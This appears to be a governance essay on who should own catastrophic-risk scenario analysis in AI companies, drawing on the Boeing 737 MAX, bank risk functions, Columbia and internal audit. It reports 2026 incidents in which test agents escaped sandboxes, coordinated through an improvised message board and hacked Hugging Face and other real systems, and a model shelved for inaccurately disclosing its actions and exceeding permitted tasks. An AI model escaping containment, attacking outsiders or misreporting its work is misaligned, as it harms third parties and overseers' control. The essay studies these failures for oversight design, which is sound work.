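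Aircraft engineers put each possible failure into a severity class, which determines how rare the failure has to be. As Campos and colleagues point out, the American limit is less than one in a billion flight hours for catastrophic failures and about one in 100,000 for "major" ones. Boeing's engineers classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, assuming that pilots would soon recognise it and stop it with a procedure they already knew. The milder class also called for less analysis of what might set MCAS off, and Boeing let the software rely on one sensor at a time.

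The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States, reviewed that assumption in a 2019 report on Boeing's safety assessment. Boeing had produced the nose-down movement in a simulator to test pilots, but it had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause it on a real flight. A failed sensor would also set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude, so the pilots in the simulator had a much easier problem than the crews who died.

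Boeing also had evidence against its assumption. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the US House transportation committee, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. The committee concluded that Boeing had withheld the test result from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In 2015, almost three years before the first crash, a Boeing engineer asked colleagues by email whether a single failed sensor could trigger MCAS. As the case for the first line would predict, someone in it had found the weakness, but Boeing kept the design.

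The regulator might have caught the error, but it had delegated much of the certification to Boeing. The FAA has long authorised some of a manufacturer's employees, who stay on the company's payroll, to check on the agency's behalf that a design meets the rules. According to the House committee, one of these employees agreed to a plan not to present MCAS as a new function, because a new function might lead to more scrutiny and more pilot training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator sessions. In an internal survey in 2016, 39 per cent of respondents with these delegated duties said they had perceived undue pressure.

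During development, Boeing also roughly quadrupled how far MCAS could move the tail surface. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, reported in 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments and had known too little to assess Boeing's proposals independently.

Boeing initially argued that it had followed its normal process and used the industry's standard assumptions about pilots. After the House report, it acknowledged mistakes and hard lessons, and pointed to the hundreds of thousands of hours of engineering and testing behind the revised design. In January 2021, to settle a criminal charge, it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury later acquitted him.

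The FAA promised to improve its processes but defended delegation. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. In January 2020, an expert committee appointed by the Department of Transportation found that the delegation system was sound and should be improved rather than replaced.

Boeing's defence has some force, because the four-second figure came from federal guidance, and a government engineer relying on it might have chosen the same severity class. Independence alone would not have corrected a mistake the whole industry shared. But the defence doesn't account for the test pilot's ten seconds, which were a reason to doubt the guidance. The people who knew about them worked for a company that stood to lose money from a harsher classification. A reviewer with the same data and no stake in the sale would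 at least have had less reason to ignore it.

Separating these employees from the company's interests has proved difficult. After the crashes, Boeing reorganised their unit. In 2024, an expert panel required by Congress found that the new arrangement gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere, but that they could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings that determine who is furloughed first.

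### The 2026 testing incidents

Boeing was selling aircraft, and its engineers could see what a delay would cost. In the summer of 2026, models that AI companies were still testing failed in ways that looked catastrophic but did not cause catastrophic harm. The leading model in the most serious case was never meant for release.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises that case. OpenAI was running its models as agents in sealed environments to measure how well they could attack computer systems. It had switched off some of its product safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. Many of the tasks were extremely hard, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. Some agents began to look for the answers elsewhere. They got out of the test environment, exchanged unauthorised messages, and between 11 and 13 July broke into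 the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI lists several earlier signs of trouble.

| Date in 2026 | What people or tools at OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Training and testing went on |
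| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to agents in a test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that an intruder had administrator-level control of an internal service | Staff took the service offline and repaired it, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them with Hugging Face the next day |

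Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether OpenAI's own data was affected.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, the earliest in April, three Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. An outside testing company, Irregular, had supplied the environments. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Nobody at either company had noticed the intrusions, and neither had the two victims that Anthropic was able to reach by the time it published. Anthropic considers this closer to an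 operational failure than to misbehaviour by the models, although one of them continued its attack after recognising that the target was real.

Both companies wrongly assumed that isolation would hold, but their mistakes differed. Anthropic believed its environment had no internet connection. It could have tested this before the first run by trying to reach the internet from inside, and it lists such checks among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. OpenAI knew its environment had some routes to the outside and had controls intended to prevent unauthorised network activity. It describes those controls as a balance between security and usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time. It had not expected agents in separate tests to work together and combine several weaknesses.

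Neither company appears to have published a scenario, written before these events, in which a test environment fails and the agents inside attack someone else. OpenAI's framework would cover such a case under its loss of control category, which includes a model that evades its developer's controls. But the framework's risk levels describe what a model can do, not what happens when its test environment fails, and the framework lists isolation only as one of the safeguards. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and "in some cases" to those it uses internally. Anthropic now acknowledges that an environment with nothing real inside can look low-risk, and that it needs to change how it models such threats.

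This is a real case of the omission in the earlier example, which left out the less restricted internal version. A scenario about the version customers use would have looked reassuring. When OpenAI later repeated the tests with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100.

The incidents support the claim that insiders learn of problems first. A team at OpenAI saw the forbidden behaviour about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, when no outsider could have known about it. OpenAI's staff also repaired the damage of early July within two days. But they fixed only the weaknesses they had found, and the agents were back on the internet the day after testing resumed.

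The knowledge also failed to spread. The responders on 27 June knew that agents were using an improvised message board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July were not aware of the board or its significance. The "first line" consists of many separate teams, and what one of them knows may never reach the person who decides whether to continue. A named risk owner for containment would have given the team in May somebody to tell. At Anthropic, even a named owner might not have been enough, because each company misunderstood what the other had set up.

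Both cases look more like honest optimism than deliberate softening to meet a launch date, but the evidence is incomplete. OpenAI is still reviewing how it responded to the early signals, and it asked METR and another outside organisation, Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warnings in May and June came before that period.

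OpenAI calls the incident a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. The combination may be rare in any single run, but a company that runs a very large number of tests should expect rare combinations. Its staff could also have looked up how many tasks no model had ever solved. In a reverse stress test, they would have started with an attack on an outside company and asked what might make an agent attempt one. Someone who knew about the 198 unsolved tasks would have had a good chance of identifying them as a possible cause.

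### Which decisions the first line should hold

Product and research teams should be responsible for supplying technical evidence, because nobody else can do it as well or as quickly. They should be required to hand over everything relevant. They should also be able to add any scenario to the list without asking permission, but they should need permission to remove one, because the team that built an environment may sincerely but wrongly believe that it cannot leak.

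Severity is the decision that product and research teams are least suited to make alone. At Boeing, the severity class determined how much further analysis the engineers had to do, so a mild rating at the start led to less rigorous work later. Someone without a stake in the product should set the severity using the team's test results, and the team should be free to dispute it.

Engineers can be excellent at challenging another team's scenario, but not their own. A first-line executive has to take part in the approval, because the money and staff for any repairs will come from that executive's budget. The same executive is usually responsible for the release date, so a second person who isn't should also approve. Product and research teams should not be responsible for checking the whole process.

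A company could keep most of the speed of the first line by letting the team make a scenario more severe, or stop a test, without asking anybody. The team would need the agreement of someone outside it to make a scenario milder, or to continue a test after a serious warning. Under that rule, the on-call staff at OpenAI could have stopped the test on 27 June on their own, but would have needed agreement from outside their team to let it continue. The rule would interrupt some harmless tests, and a company can't send every alert to a second person, so the scenario would have to specify in advance which events count as serious, such as agents in separate tests exchanging messages. The engineers who run the tests are the best people to write that list.

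## An independent risk function as owner

A risk function without product or research duties loses nothing if a release is delayed, so it is the natural candidate for setting the severity of a scenario. But its staff didn't build the system, so they start out knowing less about it than the people they are supposed to challenge.

### Running the example from the second line

Suppose the company gives the escaping agent scenario to a risk officer with two technical staff, three weeks before the release. The officer first commissions a draft. The engineer who built the test environment writes the technical part, but the officer decides what it has to cover, including the customer version of the agent, the less restricted version that staff use, and every connection between the test environment and the internet.

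Before reading the team's draft, the risk officer sets a minimum severity for the scenario, in this case the agent reaching a hospital's network over a long weekend. The team can argue that this is very unlikely or show that a specific safeguard would stop it, but it can't substitute a milder scenario, such as a defaced website. An officer who reads a mild draft first may treat it as the starting point and regard anything harsher as an exaggeration.

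In the second week, the officer questions the engineers one at a time, without their manager, and asks each the same questions, such as which safeguard they trust least and what they would fix with another month. If two engineers disagree about what the logging service does, the officer investigates why. Meanwhile, the technical staff read the logs themselves and try to reach the internet from inside the test environment.

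Some disagreements will remain. The team might put the chance that both safeguards fail together at one in 10,000, while the officer, who is worried about the logging service, puts it at one in 100. The officer records both estimates rather than settling on one in 1,000, which neither side believes, and adds the reasons for each and the test that would show which is closer.

Finally, the officer sends the scenario to the chief executive, the board's risk committee, and the head of product on the same day. The head of product can attach a reply but can't edit the scenario or hold it back. Otherwise the head of product, who has the most to lose from a harsh scenario, would decide how much of it the chief executive read.

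### Effective challenge in banking

American bank supervisors call this kind of review "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, covered the statistical models that banks use to estimate things like credit losses. It defined effective challenge as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. Effective challenge depended on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. Their incentives were better when they were separate from the developers and their pay didn't reward a quick approval. They needed enough technical skill to criticise the model, and their influence came from formal authority, standing in the company and support from senior managers.

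SR 11-7 is no longer in force. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, announced on 17 April 2026 that the agencies were replacing it. The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps effective challenge and asks for much the same qualities in reviewers: expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made. It still warns banks about conflicts of interest between model developers and validators.

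However, the agencies now also hold that the quality of a validation depends on how rigorous the review is rather than on how the bank organises its risk function. They have made the guidance unenforceable, so supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for ignoring it.

Rigour does matter, since a separate department that never runs a test provides no challenge. But outsiders can easily check who a reviewer reports to, while they may have to repeat much of a review to judge its rigour. A board that stopped considering reporting lines would need another way to tell a rigorous review from a polite one.

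The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance because such systems are new and changing quickly. An AI company can borrow the idea, but the guidance doesn't cover it. The Federal Reserve recommends that banks compare a model's output with what later happened, even where the model relies heavily on expert judgement, but an AI company can't check its catastrophic scenarios in this way.

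Banks face a similar problem with operational risk, the risk of loss from fraud, failed systems, human error and outside events such as cyberattacks. The worst of these losses are rare, so banks ask groups of experts to write scenarios estimating them. In its 2011 guidelines for banks that modelled this risk themselves, the Basel Committee called for robust independent challenge of the scenarios, led by the bank's central operational risk function. It also asked for documented reasoning and measures against bias, including bias from people with an interest in the answer. The Committee has since replaced those banks' own models with a standard formula for calculating capital, but in its revised principles of 2021 it still calls for independent review of scenarios because the process is so subjective.

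### What risk functions changed at banks

The best evidence that a second opinion improves decisions comes from mortgages. In *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, Berg (2015) studied more than 75,000 applications at a large European bank between 2008 and 2011. A risk manager also had to approve any loan rated worse than a cut-off. Loans just on either side of the cut-off are nearly alike, so a sharp difference in their default rates probably comes from the risk manager's involvement. The bank also moved the cut-off during this period, so Berg could compare similar loans with and without the required approval. He estimated that involving a risk manager reduced the default rate by more than half.

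The loan officers could not choose which cases the risk managers saw, because the rating decided that. But people can still manipulate such a rule. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020), in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, found that loan officers whose pay depended on volume were more likely to change the inputs and rerun the rating after an application failed. An AI company that sends a scenario to its risk function only when a test score passes a threshold should therefore count how many times the team ran the test.

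Two other studies compare whole banks. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scores the strength of the risk function at large American banks from 1995 to 2010, using factors such as whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it. They also had lower tail risk, measured by the average loss on a bank's shares over its worst days of the year.

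Aebi, Sabato and Schmid found in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012) that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and a better return on equity in 2007–2008 than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. More familiar signs of good governance, such as an independent board, mostly made no difference or were associated with worse results.

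Neither comparison proves that the risk function was the cause. A cautious bank might appoint a powerful risk officer and also avoid risky mortgages, so it would have done better in the crisis even if the officer had no effect. Berg's design deals with this problem much better, but it concerns ordinary loans at one bank.

Applying Berg's figure to catastrophic scenarios would be a mistake. A risk manager who doubts an applicant's stated income may have seen many similar loans go bad, while a risk officer at an AI company has never seen an AI catastrophe and may be no better than the engineers at guessing its probability. The risk officer can still do the part of the job that doesn't require a record of losses. As a second reader, the officer can notice that two safeguards share a logging service, that nobody tested half of the escape routes, or that the scenario for an internal model assumes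 the safeguards that apply to customers.

### Assigned critics and real dissenters

A company could seek the same benefit with fewer resources by asking somebody on the team to argue against the draft. In *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, Schwenk (1990) pooled the results of experiments on this technique, mostly from laboratories. In a typical experiment, some participants received an expert's recommendation, while others also received a formal critique of it. Schwenk found that those who received the critique generally made better decisions.

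But a critic playing a part seems less effective than one who means it. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups containing a genuine dissenter with groups in which someone had been told to argue the minority view. The genuine dissenter stimulated more and better solutions than any of the three versions of the assigned role, including one in which the group knew that the advocate really held the view. *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (Nemeth, Connell and colleagues, 2001) found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for the position they already held.

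The findings are compatible because Schwenk compared assigned criticism with no criticism, whereas Nemeth compared it with sincere dissent. The experiments used small groups and short tasks, and nobody's bonus depended on the outcome, but they suggest that the officer should not simply appoint a junior analyst to oppose every scenario. If an engineer already suspects that the test environment leaks, the officer should find that engineer, bring them into the review and protect them afterwards. When nobody has a real doubt, an assigned critic is probably better than none, though the group may feel afterwards that it has dealt with the objections.

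### Columbia and the technical authority

NASA had a safety organisation and engineers with real doubts when it lost the space shuttle Columbia. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers wanted images of the wing from military cameras, but the shuttle's managers did not pursue the requests. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry, the shuttle broke up, and all seven astronauts died.

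In its 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced how NASA came to accept foam strikes. Foam had come off on many flights without destroying a shuttle, and NASA increasingly treated the damage as a maintenance problem. After a large piece came off in October 2002, managers ordered an investigation but let its deadline slip until after Columbia's flight. They were also under pressure to finish a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and some had a screensaver counting down to that date.

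The board found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA should have required proof that it was safe. The engineers couldn't prove it was unsafe without the images. The safety staff attended the meetings but said little, and they depended on the shuttle programme for funding.

The board recommended an independent technical authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and decide whether to grant any waiver from them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. In the AI example, suppose a requirement bans outgoing connections from the test environment and the team wants an exception so that the agent can install software. The team would have to persuade the risk function to grant it. This would give the risk function power over the system itself, which it doesn't get by reviewing scenarios.

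NASA first set up an authority under its chief engineer, who gave individual engineers responsibility for particular systems. Within a few years, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, it moved much of this authority back into the engineering organisations at its field centres, closer to the work. It kept the separation in another form, as its rules still require technical authorities to be funded independently of the projects they oversee and let them take a dispute up their own chain of command to the administrator. When a decision puts people at risk, the rules also require the consent of those people, such as the crew, whereas a hospital that an escaped AI agent might attack has no such say in the AI company's decisions.

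The new arrangement faced a public test before the shuttle Discovery's flight in July 2006. NASA's chief engineer and head of safety both formally recommended against launching because foam on part of the fuel tank might still come loose. Griffin overruled them. He argued that the main danger was to the vehicle, since the crew could shelter on the space station if the foam did damage, and for that reason the two officials did not appeal. The flight succeeded, though that doesn't show he was right. NASA knew who had objected, why, and who had accepted the risk.

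### Safety bodies inside AI companies

OpenAI's closest equivalent to a technical authority is its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the group the power to approve the company's threat models, which describe how a model's abilities could lead to severe harm. The group can only advise on releases. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final choice and accepts any remaining risk, though the board can reverse the decision. The framework adds that the group can't "filibuster", because executives may decide without it.

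Executives also appoint the group's chair and its members, who serve one year at a time. A member who keeps recommending delays has no protection against being replaced. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the members as safety leaders from across the company, but the framework doesn't name them, so outsiders can't tell which of them also run research or product teams. In its favour, the framework requires OpenAI to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and lets employees ask for a summary. OpenAI also commits to recording foreseeable conditions that might invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk.

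A separate Preparedness team was responsible for the technical work. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson told TNW that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The *Financial Times* has not withdrawn its report. Both sides agree that different senior people are responsible for different risks, and mainly disagree about whether a Preparedness team still exists.

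The team's name matters less than those leaders' duties. Stan (2026) reported in July that OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice-president (*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). If the leaders Jain supervises belong to the merged organisation, they are not an independent second line in the sense used here.

In favor of the change, TNW reasonably argues that a central team can end up just filing warnings away, while specialists who sit with the engineers can act on them. But dividing responsibility by subject leaves gaps. A scenario in which an agent uses its hacking skills to interfere with its successor's training belongs partly to the cybersecurity leader and partly to the self-improvement leader, and either could reasonably assume the other was writing it.

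Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's highest danger levels. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied the existing framework and classified GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. By then OpenAI had paused some training and kept its largest planned run on hold, so its assessments had consequences. TNW noted that OpenAI had not said who decided to slow down.

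OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a stricter process in which a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. The company writes that the conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. At Berg's bank, by contrast, an application with a bad enough rating went to a risk manager whether or not the loan officer wanted it to. Unless someone decides in advance which cases go to the group, the people it is supposed to challenge may be able to choose them.

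Anthropic has given more formal power to one person. Under the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has revised several times since, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. The officer also handled reports that the company was breaking the policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took over the role in October 2024 from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. A chief science officer can understand the technical arguments and will get a hearing, but is also responsible for the research that a severe scenario might delay.

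Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team comes closer to an internal critic. Its job is to find ways the company's methods for keeping models under control could fail. When Anthropic published a trial report in 2025 on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, it released the team's critical review alongside it. The team has no product to ship, but it is a research team, and publishing criticism does not give it the power to stop a release.

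Google DeepMind's *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025) describes an AGI Safety Council led by Shane Legg, a co-founder and the company's chief AGI scientist. The council analyses the risks of very advanced systems and recommends safety measures. It works with a Responsibility and Safety Council, whose chairs at the time were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a senior director for responsibility. King's job was the closest of the three to a second-line role, because Legg had research duties and Ibrahim was responsible for running the whole company.

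All three companies have put senior insiders in these roles, favouring competence and influence over independence. That choice is defensible, because a newly hired risk officer whom nobody listens to wouldn't provide effective challenge either. But under the European Union's Code of Practice, the senior person who monitors these risks should have no responsibility for research or product development. NASA's experience also suggests that a company can combine competence, influence and independence by giving a respected engineer a separate budget and no responsibility for the schedule.

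### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra the following month. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests GPT-6.1 Astra didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission to do, without checking first.

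According to *The Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI found the model better than earlier ones at completing demanding tasks without help, and less likely to give up when it met an obstacle. But it sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Jain told the newspaper that keeping a model within its limits trades off against making it persistent enough to be useful, and that this model had not met the company's standard.

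Jain explained the decision, but neither Jain nor public reports identify who at OpenAI made it. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate would have made it after advice from the Safety Advisory Group, but OpenAI has not published what the group advised or whether anyone disagreed. The public record therefore does not show whether a second line stopped the release or executives reached the same conclusion by themselves.

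The decision, which came the day before the company's annual developer conference, shows that an AI company can act on its own tests even when doing so is expensive and embarrassing. It is weaker evidence about scenario analysis, because the published reasons concern how the model behaved in tests, not what that behaviour could lead to. Staff could also see that the new model did worse than the old one on the same measures, whereas a catastrophic scenario seldom has such a benchmark.

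The decision also applied only to the public release. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Jain as saying OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but has an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. A risk function that could block releases but had no say over internal testing would have had no power to prevent July's attack on Hugging Face.

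### Formal and real authority

A risk officer can't use a veto against a danger that nobody has mentioned. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. A manager who has the right but lacks the information will usually accept the recommendation of a better-informed subordinate, as long as their interests overlap enough, which gives the subordinate real authority.

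Their model is simple enough to apply to the escape scenario. Let E be the probability that the risk officer learns the relevant facts independently, and e the probability that the product team learns them. With probability E, the officer knows the facts and decides on their own judgement. With probability (1 − E)e, only the team knows the facts, and the officer follows its recommendation. With probability (1 − E)(1 − e), neither knows. The table uses invented numbers.

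| Officer learns the facts (E) | Team learns the facts (e) | Officer's judgement decides | Team's judgement decides | Neither knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| 60% | 90% | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| 60% | 45% | 60% | 18% | 22% |

In the first row, the officer has a formal veto, but the team decides more than three times as often. The second row shows the benefit of better access. The third shows a drawback that Aghion and Tirole identified. The team's reward for finding something out is proportional to 1 − E, the chance that the officer doesn't know enough to overrule it. When E rises from 20 to 60 per cent, that reward halves. If the team's effort also halves, the probability that nobody knows the facts rises from 8 to 22 per cent.

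The third row probably exaggerates the danger. Engineers learn most of what they know about a test environment by building and repairing it, which they would do even if an officer could overrule them. But the danger is still a reason for the officer to treat engineers as colleagues whose warnings can change the scenario, rather than collecting their documents and deciding alone.

The model also leaves out deception by a team that controls what the officer sees. The company can make such deception harder by giving the risk function its own access to logs and test environments, a budget for its own experiments, and engineers who join it from the product teams for a year or two. They bring fresh knowledge, but they should not review their former team's work, and their former manager should have no influence over their next promotion.

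In Aghion and Tirole's model, no project goes ahead when neither side knows the facts, because one chosen blindly could be disastrous. In a company with a release date, the launch goes ahead unless somebody stops it. The company would have to reverse that default, so that missing information about a serious scenario delays the release until someone finds that information. The team would then have a reason to tell the officer what it knows. It would also have to show that the system was safe, as the Columbia board wanted NASA to do.

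An officer who used this power over every unanswered question would soon lose the support of senior managers and the influence required for effective challenge. The company should therefore limit the power to scenarios above the minimum severity and to questions that the officer wrote down before the final week. Within those limits, the risk function is a better owner of severity and challenge than the product team. It should also provide the second signature on the final scenario, but it can't credibly certify its own work.

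## Internal audit as owner

Someone outside the risk function has to check whether that function challenged the product team properly and whether anyone listened. Banks and listed companies normally give this job to internal audit, the third line. In the example, an auditor would leave it to others to decide whether the escaped agent could reach a hospital, and would check how the company arrived at its answer and how far the board could rely on it.

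Internal audit reports to the board because most directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) points out that executives may tell the board what they think it wants to hear. For example, a chief risk officer might report that the risk of an escape is low. The head of internal audit, usually called the chief audit executive, could then warn the board that the method behind that estimate is flawed. If auditors reported to the chief executive instead, their criticism would have to go through someone it might be about.

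### Why auditors should not write the scenarios

Internal auditors have no launch to protect and are supposed to see everything, which could suit them to writing the scenarios, but they couldn't then vouch for their own work. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) bar auditors from vouching for work they have run in the previous 12 months, because of "self-review bias", the tendency to overlook mistakes in one's own work.

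An auditor who set the severity of the escape scenario this September therefore couldn't vouch for it until next September. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) says major models come out roughly every 110 days. At that rate, about three would be released before the auditor could vouch for the severity.

If the whole audit team owns scenario analysis, assigning a different auditor to review it doesn't help. Somebody outside the audit function has to oversee any audit of an activity the chief audit executive is responsible for, so the company could no longer rely on internal audit for an independent review of its scenario analysis.

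Auditors may still give advice, as long as they don't take on management's responsibilities. For example, they could suggest that every scenario list the evidence for each assumption. But an auditor who advises that a hospital is too extreme a target has in effect decided how severe the scenario should be, which is management's responsibility.

### Auditing the escape scenario

Suppose a finished version of the escape scenario assumes that staff would notice the agent within ten minutes, and an auditor asks where that figure came from. It might come from a drill in which the monitor raised an alert, or somebody might have copied it from last year's scenario, where it was also a copy. If nobody had a basis for the figure, the auditor can report that without knowing the correct one.

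The auditor then compares the dated drafts and lists what changed, who asked for each change, and why. The result might look like this invented example:

| Change between drafts | Who asked for it | Reason on record |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs for ten minutes instead of a long weekend | Product manager | New monitor installed |
| The agent defaces a website instead of reaching a hospital network | Head of product | "More realistic" |
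| The chance that both safeguards fail drops from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 | Engineer | None |

The new monitor might justify the shorter time, and the auditor can check whether it works. Nobody has given evidence for removing the hospital.

It also helps to count how many changes made a scenario milder. If each change to severity or likelihood were equally likely to go either way, nine or more out of ten would make the scenario milder only about 1 per cent of the time. Such a result doesn't prove softening, because some authors deliberately start with a harsh draft and one change often leads to another. But the count can reveal honest optimism that is hard to spot when each change looks reasonable on its own.

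Comparing drafts won't reveal what the writers left out before the first one. The German banks' loan estimates suggest a lot of softening happens at that stage, so the auditor also has to ask the engineers which cases they expected to find on the list.

To check whether dissent reached the board, the auditor starts with the people who disagreed. If an engineer suspected that the test environment leaked, the auditor looks for that suspicion in the risk officer's file, then in the summary for executives, then in the directors' papers, and notes where it was left out. Gomez and colleagues similarly suggest looking for any release that went ahead despite recorded but unresolved safety concerns. Such a release isn't necessarily a mistake, since directors can hear an objection and reject it, but the auditor has to establish that they heard it.

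Finally, the auditor can compare old scenarios with later incidents. In 2026, OpenAI's staff took almost eight weeks to stop the tests after they first noticed agents with forbidden internet access. If an earlier scenario had assumed that staff would stop an agent within minutes, an auditor could have asked the team that wrote it to explain the difference. A single incident is good evidence of how quickly people react, though weak evidence of whether a very small probability was correct. The comparison is possible only if the records survive. Gomez and colleagues give an invented audit finding in which a company's routine deletions had removed key data before anyone could investigate.

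### Schuett's argument and his caveats

Schuett argues that audit would be especially useful for checking model evaluations. The people who test a model during training are often the people who build it, and they may play down a worrying result without realising it. Auditors could attend the meetings where the testers discuss their results, and could challenge biased interpretations. They could also check whether a company keeps the promise in its safety framework to pause when its safeguards are inadequate. Everyone involved has a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate, because a pause is so expensive.

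Schuett also expects auditors to give directors a more accurate picture of the risk. His example is OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, reportedly because members felt he had withheld important information. Schuett admits it's hard to tell whether an audit function would have changed anything.

The evidence that internal audit works is encouraging but indirect. Schuett cites studies that associate it with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial performance. But well-run companies may simply be more willing to pay for good auditors. Fraud, unlike AI catastrophe, is also common enough for researchers to count.

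Schuett acknowledges that internal audit can cause friction. He thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of the methods OpenAI used in its six months of safety work on GPT-4. Correcting those flaws and repeating the assessment might have taken further weeks or months. He considers such a delay good for society and possibly for the company, but executives who expect one have a reason to keep auditors away.

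Senior managers can also capture an audit function informally, for example through pay, even if it formally reports to the board. The Institute of Internal Auditors warns against basing auditors' pay mainly on the opinions of the managers they examine, because that would reward leniency. It also warns against rewarding auditors for the number of problems they find, because that would encourage them to report trivial ones.

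Schuett's last caveat is that the benefits depend on able people, and few candidates know both AI and auditing. He suggests training auditors in AI and AI governance specialists in auditing. An auditor who didn't understand AI could confirm that the right people had signed the scenario in the example, but not that the monitor it relied on existed. Schuett also says a company might care more about being seen to have an audit than about what the auditors find.

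### What to audit, with whom and how often

In a paper for Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, Gomez and colleagues describe how a company might set up an internal audit function. They distinguish audits of the model, of the systems around it, and of the company's governance.

A model audit of the escape scenario would check whether the tests of the agent's ability to escape were sound, perhaps by repeating them. This gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it needs scarce specialists, can delay a release, and goes out of date quickly. A system audit would test whether the monitor raises an alert and whether anyone responds to it. It could show that staff would catch an escaped agent, but not how often the agent would try to escape.

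A governance audit would examine who approved the scenario and what they knew at the time. This kind of audit costs the least and stays valid the longest, but a company can pass it even if its safeguards fail. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had documented its risks and incident procedures but had not fixed known weaknesses before its 2017 data breach.

A governance audit is the type of audit most likely to detect softened scenarios, because people soften them in drafts and meetings. Auditors should combine it with at least a few tests of the systems. Otherwise they might certify that the right people approved a statement about the monitor without discovering that the statement is false.

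Gomez and colleagues favour staffing internal audit with a chief audit executive inside the company who can bring in outside specialists. Employees understand the company and can work within its security system, but outsiders may suspect them of going easy on their employer. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but the company has to share sensitive information with it, and the firm may want to sell the company other services. The British bank Monzo used an outside firm for internal audit in 2018, then a mixed team, and by 2024 did most of the work itself.

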